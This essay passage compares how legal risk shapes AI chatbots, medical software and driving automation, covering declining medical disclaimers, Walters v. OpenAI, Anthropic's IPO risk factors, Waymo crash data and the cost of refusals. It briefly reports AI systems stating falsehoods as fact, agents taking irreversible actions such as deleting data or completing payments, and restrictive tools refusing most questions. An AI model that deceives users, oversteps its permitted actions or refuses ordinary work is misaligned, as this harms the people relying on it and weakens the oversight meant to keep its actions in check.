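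The same companies leave customers responsible for professional advice. One likely reason is that a developer has some control over copyright claims, because it chooses its training data and can filter out close copies of existing works. It has much less control over whether a patient describes a symptom correctly or follows the advice. Lawyers may therefore widen the use of a general model where the company can estimate and control its losses, and attach conditions elsewhere.

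### Advertising without a medical purpose

In 2023, the American law firm Mintz set out the standard advice on describing chatbots that people might ask about their health. According to its *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, a company that does not promote or encourage medical use should fall outside medical device law, even if it knows that people ask its chatbot for medical advice.

Mintz's advice is less well supported now. The law firm assumed that developers did not train chatbots specifically to answer medical questions well, but OpenAI has since set up a health team. Mintz also relied on the FDA's rule about known but unintended uses, which does not cover products without authorisation.

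Companies still use the same kind of wording for products clearly related to medicine. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of answers from ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. Both companies say their products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet Anthropic lets subscribers give Claude their lab results and health records.

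### Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that medical disclaimers had become rarer in chatbots' answers. If lawyers decided what chatbots write, disclaimers should have become common there too. The researchers collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines and health websites, and 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to models released over the previous few years.

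The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the response included an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count. They tested the models through the interface that programmers use, so the results leave out any warning that a company displays in its own app. The table gives the results for the written questions.

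| Year of the model's release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes only from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence of what chatbots in general did that year. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. It included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which implies that the other eight models averaged only about 1.3%. Disclaimers had therefore nearly disappeared from most developers' 2024 models.

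Sharma and colleagues' figures for disclaimers on medical images are inconsistent. They report that the rate fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those from 2025. But Google's 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. OpenAI's and xAI's models gave none, and Anthropic's gave very few. The average across the four models is about 10%, so the fall was smaller than reported and depended heavily on the company.

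A chatbot can also warn a patient without describing its own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. xAI's Grok 3, one of the four models, had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, but 89% of its answers in this one explicitly told the patient to seek medical help.

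Even the frequency of explicit disclaimers varies greatly with the test. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 96.9% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found almost none in late-2024 versions of the same model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The decline that Sharma and colleagues measured is therefore good evidence that explicit disclaimers became rarer under their test conditions, but much weaker evidence that chatbots stopped urging caution.

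The researchers could not tell why disclaimers declined. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, said that companies might be dropping them to win trust and increase use. Image models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to give fewer disclaimers, so developers may also have thought that better models needed fewer warnings. Either explanation suggests that lawyers have more control over the terms of use, which few people read, than over the models' answers, where repeated warnings might drive users away.

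### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings have already helped a chatbot company in court. ChatGPT produced a false statement for a journalist named Riehl that Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, she did so for three independent reasons.

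The judge held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate (MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025)), and the answer contained contradictions. Riehl admitted that he had not believed it (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025)). The judge also held that Walters was a public figure who could not prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility (Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025)). OpenAI would have won on that ground even if the judge had given the warnings no weight.

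ChatGPT's warnings mattered in *Walters* because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Warnings would help less against a lawsuit by a patient who believed a chatbot's answer about a dose and took too much. A court would have to consider whether a general warning was adequate for a danger the company could foresee. *Walters* is also a single trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow. Still, it gives lawyers a reason to recommend warnings, which cost much less than preventing ChatGPT from discussing real people.

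### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors may sue if it leaves one out. Its lawyers therefore have to publish some concerns that would otherwise stay in private memos. In the filing Anthropic made on 26 October 2026, these *risk factors* took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Length is a poor measure of danger, however, since the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

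Anthropic builds agents that keep deep access to a customer's systems and can work largely alone for days, so a mistake could delete data or complete a payment that is hard to reverse. The company warned that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" against the resulting claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which relays a September Reuters report. Anthropic also told investors that the law had not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, or when they bind the organisation using the agent.

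Anthropic thus publicly doubts the protection its own contracts provide. Regulators have not removed the uncertainty. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that developers, or the users who instruct the agents, would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

The legal risks in Anthropic's IPO filing come mainly from agents' autonomy, and the filing is not evidence that they led the company to offer fewer uses. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company was expanding Claude's role in financial advisers' software at the time, while an FTC inquiry was open.

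## Whether the narrower designs are the safer ones

Narrowing a product because of legal risk does not necessarily make people safer. A system may do little harm per use, yet total harm can rise if its limits push people towards something worse. Suppose a medical app gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, and a general chatbot does so in one out of 200. The app is five times safer per question, but that doesn't help people who have stopped using the app because it refuses most of what they ask.

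### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a system limited to certain places can be safe. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58).

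The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same cities and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's record in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government, covering crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police about each crash. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same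 areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, though that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

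Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo (2024) published results from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. It had 86% and 90% fewer than human drivers of newer cars with modern safety features. Waymo had few claims in total. Human Progress, a website that reposted Waymo's summary, lists nine for property damage and two for injury, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers.

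The claims study covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo has now driven. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants more data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims. NAMIC says insurers cannot price automated miles differently from human-driven ones until they have that data.

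### How much the limited area contributes

Some of Waymo's advantage may come from easier roads. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, although Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit to confirm it.

But the advantage has not shrunk as Waymo has expanded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The figure is now 82%, across 38 times the distance and in more cities. If easy roads explained the whole difference, it should have shrunk as Waymo added harder ones. But Waymo's technology also improved over this period, which could have hidden the effect of harder roads.

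Other companies' robotaxis show that restricting a system to a small area is not enough to make it safe. General Motors' Cruise ran driverless cars mostly on slow streets in San Francisco. In 2023, one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise soon ended its driverless service. Cruise did not publish its mileage, so nobody can calculate its crash rate in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had a crash record four to eight times worse than human drivers'. That may exaggerate the gap, because robotaxi companies report minor bumps that most drivers would not. Tesla and Waymo both limited where their taxis drove in Austin, but their reported results were very different.

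Even a safe robotaxi reduces total harm only if it replaces enough human driving. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, 100 million robotaxi miles would lead to 128 crashes, and 100 million human-driven miles to 406. But robotaxis drive empty between passengers and carry people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. If those 100 million robotaxi miles replaced fewer than about 32 million miles of human driving, total crashes would rise.

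Narrow scope also limits how much good a safe system can do. In the areas and years the IIHS study covered, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every mile a Waymo taxi drove without a driver. Even if the taxis had never crashed, they would have had almost no effect on the cities' total crashes.

### Whether human supervision makes a system safer

Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, have a weaker record. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of BMW and Nissan cars that found little evidence of a safety benefit. In the first, Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further.

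In the second study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 states. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings hit the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues without them. For Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, the reduction was 62%, but Level 2 may not explain the difference. The reduction was the same on slow roads, where the system offers drivers little, as on fast ones. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that there was no clear evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Neither study shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer systems may perform better.

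Tesla's own data are more favourable. Its *Article 39*, a collection of studies prepared for European regulators, compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with Teslas that people drove themselves with the safety features on. According to EVwire, the customer data cover about 70,000 users in five countries from April to August 2026. zecar reports that Tesla recorded no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with the system on.

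Comparing Teslas with Teslas is fairer than comparing them with older cars. But drivers choose when to use the system, so they may turn it off in the conditions where crashes are most likely. No outside body has audited the figures, and Tesla prepared them to win approval across the EU. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman criticises Tesla for leaving injuries out of its published safety figures and says it seems to have undercounted severe crashes. Supervised driving may now be safer than ordinary driving, but the independent evidence does not yet show this.

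People get worse at supervising a system as it improves, which is one reason to doubt supervision. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Its driver will probably not be ready to brake when it misses the next one. A driver whose car missed half the signs would watch for every sign or turn the system off.

Two crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, show how supervision can fail. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Fords travelling at more than 70 mph hit stationary vehicles at night. The crashes killed three people, and the agency found no sign that the drivers or the cars braked or steered away just before impact.

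Ford used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset its timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Both crashes happened on interstate highways, the kind of road carmakers design these systems for, so limiting BlueCruise to highways would not have prevented them. Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens, and one of the drivers was also impaired and speeding.

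### Handing control back at Level 3

Level 3 cars hand control back to the driver in some conditions, a hazard that neither ordinary cars nor driverless taxis have. A narrow operational design domain can make these handovers more frequent. Drive Pilot, for example, needed the driver to take over whenever it met heavy rain, roadworks or the end of its mapped route.

Koopman writes that people who have stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to understand what is happening around them, but a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash in a few seconds. He is discussing Level 2, but the problem should be at least as serious at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away. At 95 km/h, Drive Pilot's later top speed, a car covers about 160 metres in six seconds and about 530 metres in 20. It must drive safely over that distance while the driver works out what is happening, perhaps in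 conditions it was not designed for. A car can warn the driver early when its mapped route is about to end, but not when a load has just fallen from a lorry.

Suppose one Level 3 car reaches a limit of its automated system every 20 km and another every 200 km. Over 10,000 km, the first car's driver has to take over 500 times and the second car's driver 50 times. The first driver faces more total danger from handovers unless each one is at least ten times safer than in the second car. Low speed makes handovers less dangerous, so a narrow system that works only in slow traffic may still be the safer one.

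Drivers can also lose track of whether the automation is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly thought his Tesla's Level 2 system was on. The car veered into oncoming traffic, and he broke several bones. A Level 3 driver who switches between driving and reading could make the same mistake.

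IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Level 3 cars are very rare, so the size of the handover hazard is uncertain. Carmakers can reduce the hazard by designing the car to stop by itself if the driver does not respond, as Mercedes did. Waymo avoids it by never asking a passenger to drive. Its taxis also have strict geographic limits, but Waymo can refuse in advance any trip that would cross them.

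### Restricted medical tools and unrestricted chatbots

Medical software has a similar problem at the edge of its scope, except that a patient whose question it refuses can ask another system. Participants in the MHRA workshop recognised that this other system may be a general chatbot without guardrails.

Whether guardrails reduce total harm depends on how many patients switch to the chatbot. Suppose patients ask the medical app 100,000 questions a year. Without guardrails, it gives 300 dangerous answers. With them, it would give 100 if everyone stayed, but some patients take their questions to the chatbot, which gives a dangerous answer to one question in 200.

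| Share of questions that move to the chatbot | Dangerous answers from the app | Dangerous answers from the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| 75% | 25 | 375 | 400 |

In this invented example, the guardrails do more harm than good if more than half of the questions move from the app to the chatbot. If the patients who leave the app see a doctor instead, the guardrails help more than the table shows. If the chatbot is nearly as accurate as the app, switching hardly matters.

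The workshop participants gave no estimate of how many patients switch, and the popularity of ChatGPT for health questions does not show how many users tried a regulated tool first.

The accuracy figures for narrow tools and general chatbots are also hard to compare. IDx-DR's trial measured how often it correctly detected one disease, while Reis and colleagues measured how often chatbots told patients to consult a professional. The chatbots nearly always did, which is somewhat reassuring about patients who switch to them, but a chatbot can recommend a doctor and still be wrong about how urgent the problem is. A fair test would give the same patients' questions to a specialised tool and a general chatbot, and count the harm from both wrong answers and refusals. If refusals were left out, a very restrictive tool could look almost perfect even if it helped hardly anyone.

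Total harm also depends on how many people use a system. Workshop participants noted that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk when a product is widely used. A chatbot that made one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 answers would make 5,000 over 50 million answers, while a specialised tool that made one in every 100 would make 100 over 10,000 answers. The chatbot would be far safer per answer but do more harm in total, although it would probably help many more people.

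The participants recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice. This would keep patients from switching to them, but people who cannot easily see a doctor would also lose correct advice.

### Dangers that a narrow system can miss

A broader system may be safer because it can recognise dangers outside a narrow system's task. In *Benavides*, the car detected the parked SUV, but responding to it was not one of Autopilot's functions.

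The BlueCruise crashes are similar. In both, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around stationary vehicles moments before the crash. An alert human driver would probably have taken this as a sign of danger. The NTSB found that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of stationary vehicles, highway speeds and darkness. A system that could interpret other drivers' behaviour might have slowed down before it could identify the obstacle.

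In medicine, a program that screens only for diabetic retinopathy may correctly report that a patient doesn't have it, but miss a different eye disease. A more general system might detect the other disease, or a connection between a patient's symptoms and a new medicine. But a narrow system can handle some unfamiliar dangers by stopping, as UpDoc's app does when a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't mention. The system only has to detect that something is outside its task, which may be easier than working out what is wrong.

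A system that notices a danger may still respond badly. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, but his family blames the chatbot for his death. These cases make it plausible that breadth can protect people, but they do not show that broader systems do less harm overall.

Adding only part of a capability may be worse than leaving it out. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows to watch for every light. By this reasoning, a company that cannot make a supervised function highly reliable should leave it out.

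### Which limits make a system safer

Automatic emergency braking has the strongest safety evidence among narrow driver-assistance systems. It does one job, and only when a crash seems likely, so drivers have little reason to turn it off or stop watching the road. In the BMW and Mini cars IIHS describes, emergency braking and collision warnings were associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. This does not show that a chatbot with fewer tasks would be safer, because emergency braking backs up a person who is already driving.

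Limits on where and how a system operates also have some support, if the system enforces them. Waymo's taxis cannot drive outside the areas the company has approved. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. Its investigators listed Ford's decision to let the system run at such a speed as a contributing cause. Koopman thinks cars should enforce limits like these themselves, because drivers cannot be expected to judge exactly when haze becomes fog.

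The evidence on limiting autonomy is mixed. Waymo's cars have far more autonomy than Level 2 cars and a much better independent safety record, so requiring a human supervisor does not reliably make a system safer. Supervision works only if the person stays attentive and has time to act. A user who must approve each of an AI agent's actions has more time than a driver, but may approve a harmful one without reading it after hundreds of harmless requests. A fixed limit, such as the 20% cap on UpDoc's dose changes, does not depend on anyone's attention. However, UpDoc's clearance did not require a clinical trial to show that the cap prevents harm.

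Of these limits, claiming less on a label has the weakest evidence of improving safety, because the product itself stays the same. An honest label could still help if it led people to rely on the product less. The apparent improvement in medical devices after lawsuits is not evidence that any of these limits improve safety, because better design alone could explain it.
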